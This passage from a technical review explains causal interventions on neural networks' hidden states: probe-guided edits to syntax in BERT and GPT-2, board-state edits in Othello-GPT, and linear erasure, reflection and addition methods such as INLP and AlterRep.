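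Tucker and colleagues also overturned the 2021 conclusion that question-answering BERT doesn't use syntax. To the two kinds of question used before, they added a coordination set of 256 items such as "I saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall?" If the speaker saw only the men, then only the women were tall. Edits through dropout probes shifted the predicted start of the answer in the direction the target tree requires. On these coordination questions, ordinary distance probes at layer 2 shifted the probabilities by at most 2%, while probes with a dropout rate of 0.5 shifted them by roughly 20%. The effects were smaller for relative clauses and prepositional phrases, which had given the null result in 2021, but probes with dropout still had larger effects than those without.

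Even without dropout, the distance probes trained for longer had a small effect on the question-answering version, and this effect shrank when the researchers went back to 30 training passes. Insufficient training may therefore explain part of the original null result. The 2022 networks also differed from the 2021 one in that they came from the smaller BERT-base, and the question-answering version was trained on a later release of SQuAD. The new results refute the general conclusion that BERT does not use syntax after fine-tuning for question answering, but the researchers did not retest the exact network from 2021.

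Dropout made the probes less accurate, so better parsing cannot explain the larger effects. The most accurate probe used no dropout and produced the weakest effects, so the best probe for editing is not necessarily the most accurate one.

If question-answering BERT uses syntax, correcting a wrong parse should improve its answers. Tucker and colleagues tested this with 288 questions such as "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green. What was green?" The answer is the cabinet, but with "were" in place of "was" it would be the keys. Editing the hidden states at layer 4 towards the correct tree improved the answers. Probes with more dropout usually helped more, but those with the highest rates became less helpful when the edit continued to a very low loss. The researchers suspected that such long edits produce states unlike any that BERT would compute on its own.

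They had chosen layer 4 using a separate validation set, and the results on that set indicate how much difference dropout makes. They measured F1 there, which gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one. After edits at layer 4, F1 was between 71.9 and 73.4 with ordinary probes, depending on the stopping loss, and between 74.2 and 75.8 with a dropout rate of 0.2. The gain is modest, and as with the edits to LSTMs described earlier, the experimenter has to know the correct structure in advance. The gain is still valuable evidence, because an edit that merely disturbed the network would be unlikely to produce more correct answers.

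The team also tested two versions of BERT trained for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. One was trained on a standard dataset, and the other was also trained on HANS, a dataset built to penalise shortcuts such as assuming that a sentence follows if all its words appear in the first one. One test item paired the sentence "The person saw the keys in the cabinets which are green" with the claim that the keys are green. Both versions always predicted that the second sentence follows from the first. No edit shifted the probabilities by more than 1%, whatever the dropout rate.

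The researchers also tried injecting correct parses for sentences from HANS, such as "The doctor near the actor danced. The actor danced." The version without HANS training scored 50% because it again always gave the same answer. Injecting the correct parse made no significant difference, which is fair evidence that the edited structure doesn't affect its answers. The experiment is much less informative for the HANS-trained version, because its accuracy was already 99% and could hardly improve.

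The 2022 experiments used only nonlinear probes, so the evidence that nonlinear distance probes make better edits than linear ones still came from the original 2021 study.

### Later tests on other models

BERT dates from 2018 and is tiny by current standards, with about 110 million parameters in its base version and 340 million in its large one. It processes a whole sentence at once, whereas current chatbots use models that predict text from left to right.

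*Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models* (Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues, 2022) is the closest replication on a left-to-right model. The experiments used GPT-2 and GPT-2 XL with unfinished sentences such as "Even though the band left the party". The next words might be about something else the band did, or they might be "went on", which makes "the party" the subject of a new clause. An unfinished sentence doesn't have a full parse tree yet, so the probes predicted the steps of a parser. The parser keeps a stack of partial trees, and at each step it either links the top two or moves on to the next word. The gradient edit made a particular step more likely.

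Eisape and colleagues compared three probes: one based on Hewitt and Manning's linear distances and depths, an MLP that read the hidden states of the top two words on the stack, and one that used attention over all the earlier words instead of a stack. Only edits through the MLP changed the continuations in the expected direction. At layer 2 of the smaller GPT-2, continuations like "went on" became about eight times as likely on average. Eisape and colleagues still describe their effects as small in absolute terms; an unlikely continuation can become eight times as likely and remain unlikely. The edits also affected control continuations that fit both readings or neither, and these effects were harder to interpret.

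The experiment supports both earlier papers. Edits using the linear distances were again weaker than those using an MLP, and edits worked better when the probes had a dropout rate of 0.4. But a nonlinear probe doesn't guarantee success, since the attention-based probe was also nonlinear and its edits failed.

Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, object that the stack-based probe assumes a specific mechanism that a language model is unlikely to contain. To avoid this assumption, they used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features in the small model Pythia-70m responded to subjects and others to objects. For sentences like "After the politician signed the bill", they switched the subject features on and the object features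 off at the last noun, and changed features that mark the end of a clause. The model then favoured "was" over a comma as the next token, which fits the reading where "the bill" starts a new clause. Changing the same number of random features had no effect. Because these edits involve no parse probe, they are independent evidence that syntactic information affects next-word predictions.

Their results for question answering are less encouraging. The language model Gemma 2 2B answered 83.3% and 70.9% of questions correctly on two types of initially misleading sentence, but changing the syntactic features that affected its next-word predictions made little difference to these answers. The features that mattered most for the answers mostly promoted "yes" or "no" regardless of the parse. These findings don't contradict those of Tucker and colleagues, whose test items were still ambiguous when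 the question was asked, whereas these sentences are no longer ambiguous by the time the model reaches the question. But the Gemma results suggest that the effect in question-answering BERT may not carry over to other models and kinds of question.

For larger models, there is more evidence about what probes can read than about what the models use. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) compared 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. How well probes recovered parse trees from a model did not predict how often it gave a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one. The study made no edits, so a model might still use the structure its probe reads.

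Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, intervened on 13 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, using hidden states from real sentences instead of gradient edits. They took versions of a sentence, such as "What did she think he ate?" and "What did she expect him to eat?", and replaced the main verb's hidden state in one version with that from another. They then measured how the linear probe's distances between other words changed at later layers. In 8 of the 13 models, the distance from "what" to the embedded subject and the distance from that subject to its verb moved in opposite directions, as their linguistic theory predicts. So the main verb affects the structure that the probe reads, but Chen and Chin leave open whether the models' behaviour relies on that structure.

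## Editing the board state in an Othello-playing transformer

The BERT experiments relied on linguists' parse trees, but a network might not represent sentences in that form. A board game removes some of this uncertainty because a short program can compute the true board after any list of moves. The program can also list every legal move on a board that researchers have altered, so Li and colleagues knew which output a successful edit should produce.

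They also wanted to contribute to a wider dispute about what networks learn when they are trained to predict the next word. Some researchers argue that these networks learn only "surface statistics", a long list of correlations between words. Others think they can learn a *world model*, an understandable model of the process that produced the text. For a list of Othello moves, that process is a game on a board, so the question is whether the network represents the state of the board and uses that representation to predict moves.

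### The game and the network

Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each disc is black on one side and white on the other. The game starts with two black and two white discs on the four centre tiles, and Black moves first. A new disc must enclose an unbroken straight line of one or more of the opponent's discs (horizontal, vertical or diagonal) between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The player then turns over all the enclosed discs. A player who has no legal move passes. The game ends when neither player can move, and whoever has more discs wins.

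A disc can change colour many times, and one move can turn over discs several tiles away. The list of moves directly shows which tiles are occupied, but working out the colours requires following all the flips. Nanda points out in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that a transformer can't loop through the moves and update the board after each one, as the obvious program would. It has a fixed number of layers, and within them it has to compute the board after each of up to 59 moves in parallel.

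Li and colleagues call their network Othello-GPT. It has eight layers with eight attention heads each. All its weights, including the token vectors, were initialized randomly, so before training the network contained no information that there was a board or that C4 lies directly below C3.

The main version was trained on 20 million synthetic games in which both sides made random legal moves. On games outside the training data, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. A second version was trained on expert championship games. There were only about 140,000 of these, a fifth of them set aside for validation, and this version's top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time.

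The synthetic network might have memorised its training games. To check this, the researchers trained another network on 20 million games, none of which began with C4. Black has only four possible opening moves (C4, D3, E6 and F5), so this removed a quarter of all possible games. The network's error rate was still only 0.02%. Some of the test boards may have occurred in training, because different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. Even so, the network would need to do more than recall sequences to give the right moves for a familiar board after an unfamiliar sequence.

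### What the probes could read

For each layer, the researchers trained 64 separate probes, one per tile, to classify the tile as black, white or empty from the latest move's hidden state. Always answering "empty" would be wrong 53% of the time. The table gives the percentage of tiles that the probes misread:

| Layer | Linear probe, trained network | Nonlinear probe, trained network | Nonlinear probe, untrained network |
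|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.9 | 11.3 | 25.5 |
| 2 | 20.5 | 7.5 | 25.4 |
| 3 | 20.4 | 4.8 | 25.5 |
| 4 | 20.6 | 3.4 | 25.8 |
| 5 | 21.1 | 2.4 | 26.0 |
| 6 | 21.6 | 1.8 | 26.2 |
| 7 | 22.2 | 1.7 | 26.2 |
| 8 | 23.1 | 4.6 | 26.4 |

At layer 7, the nonlinear probes misclassify about one of the 64 tiles per board. The best linear probes misclassify about 13 (20%), which is not much better than the 26.7% to 28.9% error of linear probes on the untrained network.

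*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) makes the linear results look even weaker. It re-examines published probing results to see how much of a probe's accuracy simpler information could explain. For Othello, one comparison is the board as it would look if no disc ever flipped. A linear probe for black, white and empty was about 75% accurate, less than this flipless board would be, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network computes flips. The nonlinear probe in the same test reached 89%, lower than Li and colleagues' best result but well above the linear probe.

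Nanda warns that a powerful enough nonlinear probe might extract the list of moves from the hidden state and compute the board itself. The untrained network serves as a control. Its hidden states also carry some information about the moves, but the same kind of probe still misread about a quarter of the tiles. A probe with one hidden layer apparently can't fully compute the board from that information, so training must have made the network's hidden states represent the board much more directly.

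The accuracy also depended on how long a tile had been in its current state. Nonlinear probes with a moderate number of hidden units did best when that was some time, but not too long. Li and colleagues infer that the network takes a while to register a change and later loses some of the information.

### Editing one tile through several layers

Suppose E6 holds a white disc and the target value is black. In the setting that worked best in the main experiment, the edit starts at layer 4. The researchers run the first four layers as usual and take the hidden state for the latest move. They apply gradient steps to this state, using layer 4's probe for E6, until the probe classifies the tile as black. Layer 5 then computes a new hidden state from the edited one and the unedited hidden states of the earlier moves. The researchers edit this new state too, using layer 5's probe for E6, and repeat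 the process through layer 8. The network's final linear step then turns the last edited state into scores for the 60 tiles.

The gradient passes only through the small probes, not through the network's layers, so the network runs just once, with a pause after each layer from the fourth onwards.

The repeated edits are necessary because later layers tend to undo the first one. Li and colleagues illustrate this with an edit meant to make the disc on C4 black. After they edited the state at layer 5, the probe there classified the disc as black. But after layer 6 ran, and before any edit at that layer, its probe classified the disc as its original colour again. They edited the state again at layer 6 and at the layers above, and eventually the later layers stopped restoring the old colour.

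Li and colleagues attribute this to the hidden states of earlier moves. The edit changes only the latest move's hidden state, so attention in the next layer can still draw information about the original game from the others. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* adds two possible causes. Each layer adds to the hidden state without erasing it, so information from earlier layers may survive the edit and remain available to later ones. The network may also compensate for the edit, as some language models do when researchers disable one component and others take over its function.

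As Nanda notes, Othello-GPT was trained with dropout inside the network, which rewards storing information redundantly and so makes it more likely that copies of the old value will survive an edit. Tucker and colleagues had the same problem with BERT and addressed it by using dropout in the probe. Li and colleagues address it more crudely, by correcting the hidden state each time the old value returns.

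Editing five layers can show that information about the board somewhere between layers 4 and 8 affects the moves, but not which layer uses it. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) discusses a related objection: if a network holds its world model at one particular layer, editing that layer should be enough. It answers that editing one layer of Othello-GPT had some effect, and that editing more layers strengthened it. On this view, several layers gradually write the board into the hidden state while also using what is already there. It may then be possible to read the board from one layer, even though controlling it requires editing several.

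### Choosing the first layer

An edit that starts at too early a layer relies on inaccurate probes. The nonlinear probes misclassify 11.3% of tiles at layer 1 and 7.5% at layer 2, because the network has not finished computing the board state by then. The gradient of such a probe is a poor guide to what should change, and Li and colleagues found these early edits risky.

If the edit starts too late, the probes detect the new disc but the predicted moves don't change to match. The researchers' explanation is that too few layers remain to work out which moves are legal on the new board. This failure suggests that the middle-layer edits work because later layers compute moves from the altered board. Those edits also extend to layer 8, whose hidden state directly determines the scores, but if they worked simply by pushing the scores towards the right moves, late edits should work too.

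Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found a similar pattern with a different kind of edit. They trained their own eight-layer network and used a linear probe to replace the board encoded at a single layer with the board that would have resulted from a different last move. They compared the network's scores with those for the intended board, averaging over 50 games. The edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits in the last two layers had no effect on the moves, although the probe was close to its highest accuracy there. They suggest that the network has finished computing the board by the middle layers and takes the information it needs from them. Their results also show that a single-layer edit can succeed, at least when it replaces the whole board.

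Li and colleagues' paper is inconsistent about the best layer at which to start editing. The main text gives layer 4, which means editing five layers, and reports an average error of 0.12 on reachable boards. An appendix gives layer 5 and reports 0.22 for the same kind of edit. The two sections may number the layers differently, but that would not explain the difference in error. Other settings may have changed between the experiments.

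### The test on reachable and unreachable boards

The main test had 2,000 cases, each consisting of an unfinished game, a tile and a target value for that tile. Legal play could produce the edited board in 1,000 cases but not in the other 1,000. *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, Kenneth Li's Gradient article about the research, gives a board with two disconnected blocks of discs as an example of one that legal play can't produce. In a real game, every new disc touches one that is already there, so all the discs stay connected.

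For each case, an Othello program listed the N legal moves on the edited board, and the researchers compared them with the network's N highest-scoring tiles. They counted a false positive for each of the network's tiles that wasn't a legal move and a false negative for each legal move missing from the network's tiles. If the edited board has eight legal moves and the network's top eight tiles include only seven of them, the case has one error of each kind and scores 2.

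| Boards | Average errors without an edit | Average errors after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Unreachable | 2.59 | 0.06 |

The scores without an edit measure how the network's ordinary predictions compare with the legal moves on the altered board. They are low because one flipped disc usually changes the legality of only a few moves.

Both lists have N entries, so every false positive comes with a false negative, and any case with a mistake has at least two errors. An average of 0.12 errors therefore means that the network's list was perfect in at least about 94% of the reachable cases. For the unreachable boards, the figure is at least about 97%.

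A general disturbance of the network could hardly produce these results, because a case scores zero only if the network predicts the complete set of legal moves for one particular board, including moves that were illegal before the edit. This test is more demanding than the one for BERT, which checked for a shift in probability between two readings of a sentence.

An edit towards a reachable board might move the hidden state close to one from another game, and the network could then output the moves it learned for that game. This can't happen with an unreachable board, which belongs to no game, so the network has to apply something like the rules of Othello to an arrangement of discs that never occurred in training. An unreachable board need not imply an unnatural hidden state, however. Li and colleagues don't explain why the errors were slightly lower on these boards.

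The test only involved flipping discs from one colour to the other, as *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* points out, so it didn't show whether a disc could be removed. It also considered only which tiles ranked highest, so an edit could get a perfect score even if it left a newly legal move with a much lower probability than the other legal moves, as long as every illegal move ranked lower still.

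The researchers also tested the extra loss term described earlier, meant to keep the other 63 tiles unchanged. It did not clearly help, and the errors did not rise or fall steadily with its weight. The highest error was 0.77, at a weight of 0.2, and the lowest was 0.19, at a weight of 0.3, which looks more like instability than an effect of the weight.

One reason may be that the plain edit already did little harm to the other tiles that affect which moves are legal. If it had often flipped neighbouring discs as well, the network would have predicted the wrong moves more often. However, many discs on a given board don't affect which moves are legal. The test would not detect a change to one of these, so low error rates can't show that the edit left the rest of the board intact.

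### Latent saliency maps

Li and colleagues also used their edits to explain individual predictions. They choose a move that the network predicts, flip each disc on the board in turn, and record how the probability of the move changes:

saliency(tile) = p(move) − p(move after flipping the disc on that tile)

They then colour each tile by its saliency to produce a *latent saliency map*. The map is "latent" because it describes the network's hidden state, whereas an ordinary saliency map shows which input tokens mattered.

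The Gradient illustrates the method with the move D6. The researchers first record its probability in an ordinary run. They then run the network again, using the probes to flip the white disc on D4 to black, and take the drop in D6's probability as the saliency of D4.

To see what the map should look like, suppose that it is White's turn, D5 is black and D3 is empty. White can play D6 only because the new disc would enclose D5 between itself and D4. White has eight legal moves, and since the training games consisted of random legal moves, a perfect network would give each a probability of 12.5%.

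If D4 becomes black, no white disc closes the line and D6 is illegal. Its probability falls to zero, so D4 has a saliency of 12.5 percentage points. If D5 becomes white, no black disc is left to enclose, so D5 also has a saliency of 12.5 points. Flipping a disc elsewhere leaves D6 legal but may change its probability slightly by changing the number of other legal moves. If White now has nine moves instead of eight, D6's probability falls from 12.5% to 11.1%, a saliency of 1.4 points.

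The maps for the synthetic network largely follow this pattern. The discs that make a move legal have high saliency, and the other discs almost always have lower saliency. In the actual map for D6, the disc on D5 contributed the most. Li and colleagues suggest that an experienced player could guess from such maps that the network predicts moves based only on whether they are legal.

The method fails when a move would flip discs in two lines. Suppose E6 is also black and F6 is white. A white disc on D6 now encloses D5 in one direction and E6 in the other. Flipping D4 breaks only the first line and flipping F6 breaks only the second, so D6 is still legal after either flip. All four discs therefore have a saliency close to zero, even though they are the only reason the move is legal.

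In Othello, a legal move needs a line with an opponent's disc *and* a disc of the player's own colour at the far end. If several lines qualify, any one of them is enough. Changing one disc at a time reveals the dependence on discs within a line but misses that one line can substitute for another. Flipping D4 and F6 together would reveal this, but a board with 30 discs has 435 pairs, and a move that works along three lines would require flipping three discs at once. Li and colleagues leave open how to extract the network's knowledge of these rules.

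Longer lines cause a milder problem. If D5 and D4 are both black and D3 is white, White can play on D6 and capture both black discs. Changing D5 to white makes the move illegal, but changing D4 to white does not, because D5 is then enclosed between D6 and D4. The map therefore highlights only D5. A player might expect it to highlight both captured discs, but the map is correct, because the move is legal whether D4 is black or white.

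The researchers compared these maps with those from a method that takes less computation and requires no edits. For each tile, they computed the direction in which moving the hidden state would strengthen the probe's current classification, and the direction that would raise the probability of the predicted move fastest. The tile's score was the dot product of the two. The resulting maps did not match the rules of Othello well, whether the probes were linear or nonlinear. Since both kinds of probe gave similar maps, Li and colleagues suspect that the method fails because it treats the network's predictions as a linear function of the hidden state. Whether a move is legal depends on combinations of discs, and a small step in one direction may reveal little about the effect of a complete flip.

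Hazineh and colleagues extended the maps to moves that are illegal on the current board. Using their linear edits at layer 6, they found that a move's score rose when a flip would make it legal and fell when a flip would make it illegal. Since the edits can both create and remove legal moves, they are less likely to be merely damaging the network's ability to predict a move.

The maps for the championship network are harder to read. Discs that make the move legal usually have high saliency, but so do many others. Li and colleagues consider this reasonable, because an expert's choice depends on much more of the board than a move's legality does. But the edits behind these maps are probably also less precise, because the nonlinear probes for this network misclassify at least 9.4% of tiles at every layer. Some of the additional saliency may therefore come from inaccurate probes.

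### A nonlinear board?

Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board appears to be "nonlinear in an essential way". The evidence seemed to favour this view, since linear probes did poorly at every layer, nonlinear probes recovered almost the whole board, and edits through the nonlinear probes changed the network's moves in line with the rules.

Nanda considered the edits very strong evidence that the probes had found something the network uses. But he was suspicious of the method, because gradient descent is powerful enough to push a network far from its normal functioning. He thought that if the network stored the board in a form it could use, simpler tools should be able to read and change it. By Nanda's account, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah predicted that the nonlinear probes were combining simpler features that the network stored linearly, while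 Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, expected the representation to be truly nonlinear.

The edits could not settle this disagreement because a successful edit is compatible with both views. A nonlinear probe can combine several linear features into an answer, and editing along its gradient will then change those features. Nanda soon found that linear probes succeed when the labels are "mine" and "yours", and Wattenberg co-authored the paper that reported this.

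## Linear edits and the linear reading of the Othello board

When a linear probe can read a property, researchers can edit the hidden state without gradient descent through a nonlinear probe. The linear probe's weights define a direction, and a short formula gives how far to move the hidden state along it. This linear edit is easier to interpret than a gradient edit because it changes the state only along that direction.

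### Erasure, reflection and addition

Suppose that a hidden state x has two coordinates, and that a linear probe for a yes-or-no property has the weights w = (0.6, 0.8), a vector of length 1. The probe's score is the weighted sum w·x. It answers "yes" if the score is positive and "no" if it is negative, so its boundary is the line where the score is zero. The states (2, 1) and (5, 5) score 2 and 7, so the answer is "yes" for both. Three linear edits change them as follows:

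| Edit | Formula | From (2, 1), score 2 | From (5, 5), score 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | x′ = x − (w·x)w | (0.8, −0.6), score 0 | (0.8, −0.6), score 0 |
| Reflection | x′ = x − 2(w·x)w | (−0.4, −2.2), score −2 | (−3.4, −6.2), score −7 |
| Addition, α = −3 | x′ = x + αw | (0.2, −1.4), score −1 | (3.2, 2.6), score 4 |

Erasure moves a state to the nearest point on the boundary. Here both states land on the same point, because they differ only in the direction the probe reads. The property then has no value. Amnesic probing uses this kind of edit.

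Reflection always produces the opposite value, but a state that starts close to the boundary hardly moves. Addition moves every state the same distance, so a strength that suits (2, 1) leaves (5, 5) on the "yes" side. A gradient edit through a linear probe for a two-valued property also moves the state along w. The main difference from addition is that the stopping rule sets the distance separately for each state.

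### INLP: erasing what linear classifiers can read

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP) to remove information such as gender from word vectors. The null space of a linear classifier is the set of vectors it scores as zero, which is the boundary line in the example above. Once states are projected onto the null space, they all score zero, so the classifier can't distinguish between them.

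Projecting out one classifier's direction rarely erases a property from a hidden state. If the state holds two copies of the property and the first classifier reads only one of them, a new classifier can still read the other after the projection. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports a case in which removing one probe direction affected a network's behaviour more than any of 200 controls but didn't erase the target property.

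INLP therefore trains a new classifier on the projected states, projects again, and continues until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common value. The complete edit is

x′ = Pₘ … P₂ P₁ x

where each P is the projection for one classifier. Every new classifier's direction is perpendicular to all the earlier ones, so for a two-valued property each round removes one dimension. What remains is the part of the hidden state that none of the classifiers could use. Too many rounds do harm, since 768 of them would remove everything from a 768-number BERT state.

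The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. Ravfogel and colleagues applied 35 rounds of INLP to GloVe word vectors, using the words most strongly associated with men or women. A linear classifier's accuracy at separating the two groups fell from 100% to 49.3%, but an MLP with one hidden layer still recovered gender 85.0% of the time. The later layers of a transformer are also nonlinear, so they might use what INLP leaves behind. If a property is the sign of a·b, as in the made-up tile used earlier, no linear classifier can read it, so INLP stops before removing anything.

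*What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?* (2024) reviews later methods for choosing the projection. R-LACE optimizes the projection against a classifier trained to recover the property. Mean projection removes the direction between the average states of the two classes, and its proponents argue that it erases more of the property than INLP does and disturbs the states less.

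### AlterRep: reflecting instead of erasing

Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, adapted INLP to set a property to a new value. They had BERT fill the blank in sentences such as "The skater the officers love ___ happy". The verb should be "is", to agree with "skater". If BERT treated the blank as inside the relative clause "the officers love", the verb should agree with "officers" instead.

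Their method, AlterRep, first runs INLP to find directions w₁ to w₈ that separate words inside relative clauses from words outside them. It then splits the hidden state into the part along these directions and the rest, x_N, which it leaves alone. The edited state is

x′ = x_N ± α(|w₁·x| w₁ + … + |w₈·x| w₈)

with a plus for "inside" and a minus for "outside". With α = 1, any component on the wrong side of its boundary moves to its mirror image, and any component already on the right side stays put. Ravfogel and colleagues used α = 4, which puts every component on the target side at four times its original distance from the boundary.

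An edit like this could change the verb directly if the directions also encoded whether verbs are singular or plural. To make that less likely, the researchers trained the classifiers on sentences in the past tense, where most English verbs have the same form in the singular and plural. They edited the blank's hidden state in one layer at a time. Every layer encoded the clause boundaries, but in BERT only edits to the middle layers changed the verb as grammar requires. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked to a considerable extent on other types, which suggests that BERT has a fairly general representation of being inside such a clause.

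### "Mine" and "yours"

None of these edits looked promising for Othello-GPT as long as linear probes couldn't tell black discs from white ones. Nanda found better labels by examining individual neurons, some of which were active on every other move. One neuron in layer 5 seemed to respond to a white disc on D1 together with a black disc on E2 when it was Black's turn, and to the opposite colours when it was White's. In both cases, the disc on D1 belongs to the opponent and the disc on E2 to the player about to move.

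Nanda then trained linear probes only on positions where Black was to move, and they predicted the colours of the discs almost perfectly. They were also fairly accurate when White was to move, provided that Nanda swapped their "black" and "white" predictions.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg tested the idea systematically. They labelled each tile "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the viewpoint of the player about to move, and trained a linear probe for every layer. At the best layer, the probe classified 99.6% of tiles correctly. With the old labels (black, white and empty), linear probes reached 75% accuracy and nonlinear probes 98.7%. Always guessing each tile's most common state at that point in the game would give 61.8%.

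Hazineh and colleagues got nearly the same result with a network they trained themselves. Their linear probes were about 75% accurate with the old labels and 99.5% accurate with the new ones. *How High Is 0.6?* reports that a classifier based on which player placed each disc, ignoring all flips, gets 81% of the new labels right. The linear probe in the same study reached 99%, so it must use information about flips.

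Evidence that doesn't depend on probes also supports the new labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found attention heads that collect information only from the current player's earlier moves, and others that collect it only from the opponent's. Hazineh and colleagues found the same kinds of head in their network. It is not obvious why a network that tracked black and white would have heads whose role alternates from one move to the next.

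### Adding a direction to the board

Nanda's first edits were reflections, which reversed the hidden state's component along the "mine" direction for one tile, usually after layer 4, and multiplied it by an adjustable factor. These edits worked in several examples but needed tuning, and one worked much better at layer 3. Newly legal moves tended to get lower scores than moves that had been legal all along.

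For the systematic test, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg used addition:

x′ = x + αv

where v is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on the chosen tile. They applied it at every layer and measured errors in the same way as Li and colleagues, on 1,000 cases. They also tried removing a disc from the board. The table gives the average number of errors per case:

| Change to the board | No edit | Gradient edit | Addition |
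|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Removing a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The difference for flipping is too small to mean much. Errors come in pairs, so an average of 0.10 errors per case means at most 50 imperfect cases out of 1,000, and 0.12 means at most 60. For removing a disc, the limits are 10 and 55, so addition may have a real advantage there.

Addition is simpler than a gradient edit, but it doesn't interfere less with the network. Li and colleagues started their edits at layer 4, whereas the additive method changes the hidden state at all eight layers. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that the network's predictions changed only if they edited enough layers. Addition also requires choosing α, while a gradient edit continues until the probe gives the target value.

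In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) changed several tiles at once by adding up their directions, and the errors stayed close to zero. They searched over ten strengths for each tile, separately for every test case, so a single fixed strength would probably do somewhat worse. Still, the result suggests that directions for different tiles interfere little with each other.

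Erasure also works on the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a test on hidden states from layer 5, where a linear probe with the new labels was 99.4% accurate. Two directions are enough to distinguish a tile's three values. After the researchers set the hidden state's components along those two directions to zero, a newly trained linear probe was only 33% accurate, no better than random guessing. They conclude that the network has only one representation of the board.

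That conclusion is slightly too strong. If a hidden state held two identical copies, a and b, a probe could give both the same weight, and removing the direction (1, 1) would erase both. The test also doesn't measure information that only a nonlinear probe can read, or information in the hidden states of earlier moves. It does show that, in this case, one round can achieve what INLP often needs many rounds to do.

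### When the network doesn't use the board

A successful edit shows that the encoded board affects the moves, but the network may have other ways to find legal moves. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found the first layer at which their probes read all 64 tiles correctly. They compared it with the first layer at which the network's leading moves were all legal when they applied its final linear step early. From about move 30, the leading moves were often all legal at an earlier layer than the one where the probes read the whole board correctly, and this became more common as the game went on.

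The pattern was similar when the researchers required only 90% of the tiles to be correct, or only the tiles that make the legal moves legal, so probe errors on a few irrelevant tiles probably don't explain it. The researchers suggest that simpler rules may be enough late in the game, when few tiles are empty and each empty tile is more likely to be a legal move.

However, the network still used the board after move 30. Edits after that point gave 0.11 errors on average, compared with 1.99 without an edit. The network may combine several methods, or make a rough prediction in the early layers and refine it in later layers with information from the board.

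Hazineh and colleagues' single-layer edits, by contrast, worked best early in the game. To replace the whole board, their method looks for a hidden state x′ that satisfies

L(x′) = s′

where L is the linear probe and s′ is the desired board. The probe turns 512 numbers into 192 scores, three for each tile, so many hidden states give the same board. They therefore trained a second linear map to convert a board back into a hidden state.

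The weaker effect late in the game fits the idea that the network relies less on the board by then. It may also reflect the method, since changing one layer leaves more of the old information in place than changing all eight. The measures also differ, since Hazineh and colleagues compared the whole pattern of scores, while Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg checked only which moves scored highest.

Hazineh and colleagues also edited smaller networks. Even a network with one layer and one attention head chose legal moves about 95% of the time, and linear probes could recover much of the board from one-layer networks. But editing this board representation did not affect the moves. A one-layer network has no later layer to compute moves from the representation, so it must compute them from something else. A network with four layers and one head responded to edits much like the full-sized network.

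### Why the old labels needed a nonlinear probe

The made-up tile explains why the two sets of labels gave different results. In that example, a is positive on Black's turn, and b is positive when the disc belongs to the player about to move. A linear probe can read "mine" or "yours" from b alone. The disc's absolute colour also depends on whose turn it is, so it is given by the sign of a·b, which no linear probe can read.

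In a real game, the turn changes after almost every move. For a black disc, b is positive on Black's turns and negative on White's. Training on all positions together makes these cases cancel out, which is why Nanda calls the old labels a pathological case for linear probes.

This account roughly predicts the 75% accuracy. About 47% of tiles are empty, so a probe that recognised every empty tile but guessed the colour of every disc would be right on 47% of tiles plus half of the other 53%, or about 74%.

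Nanda conjectured that Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe had learned to extract and combine both features, whose turn it is and whose disc it is. A gradient edit through such a probe could make a black disc white by changing either feature. If it changed only the turn, the disc's label as the current player's or the opponent's would stay the same. Legal moves depend only on these labels, so a network that computes moves from them would predict the same moves as before. The low error rates therefore suggest that Li and colleagues' edits mostly changed whose disc it was.

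A possible reason is that, as in the made-up tile, the smaller coordinate changes sign first. If the network encodes whose turn it is more strongly than who owns a given disc, the edit would then change ownership. Measuring how far real gradient edits move along the "mine" and "yours" directions would test this, but there appears to be no published comparison of the directions of gradient and linear edits.

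Existing comparisons measure only how well the edits work. Besides the Othello error rates, there is an informal report on a chess-playing network, *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*. It found that simple addition worked better than all the gradient descent and projection edits tested, though it notes that more tuning might have changed the result.

Two edits can have similar effects even when their directions differ. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained one network on both ordinary Othello and a variant in which enclosed discs leave the board instead of changing colour. The probe directions for the two games had an average cosine similarity of about 0.67, an angle of 48°. Yet adding one game's direction changed the board in the other game almost as well as adding that game's own direction. Some transfer is to be expected, because a step at 48° to a direction still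 moves 67% of its length along it. So even if the gradient edit worked by changing the linear features, it might not have followed the linear probe's direction closely.

### What depends on the label

The new results undermine Li and colleagues' conclusion that the board representation is essentially nonlinear, because they needed a nonlinear probe as a result of the labels they chose. But the results strengthen the more important claim that the network represents the board and uses it to choose moves, because a second, simpler kind of edit now supports it. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg say that their results add to the earlier work rather than contradict it.

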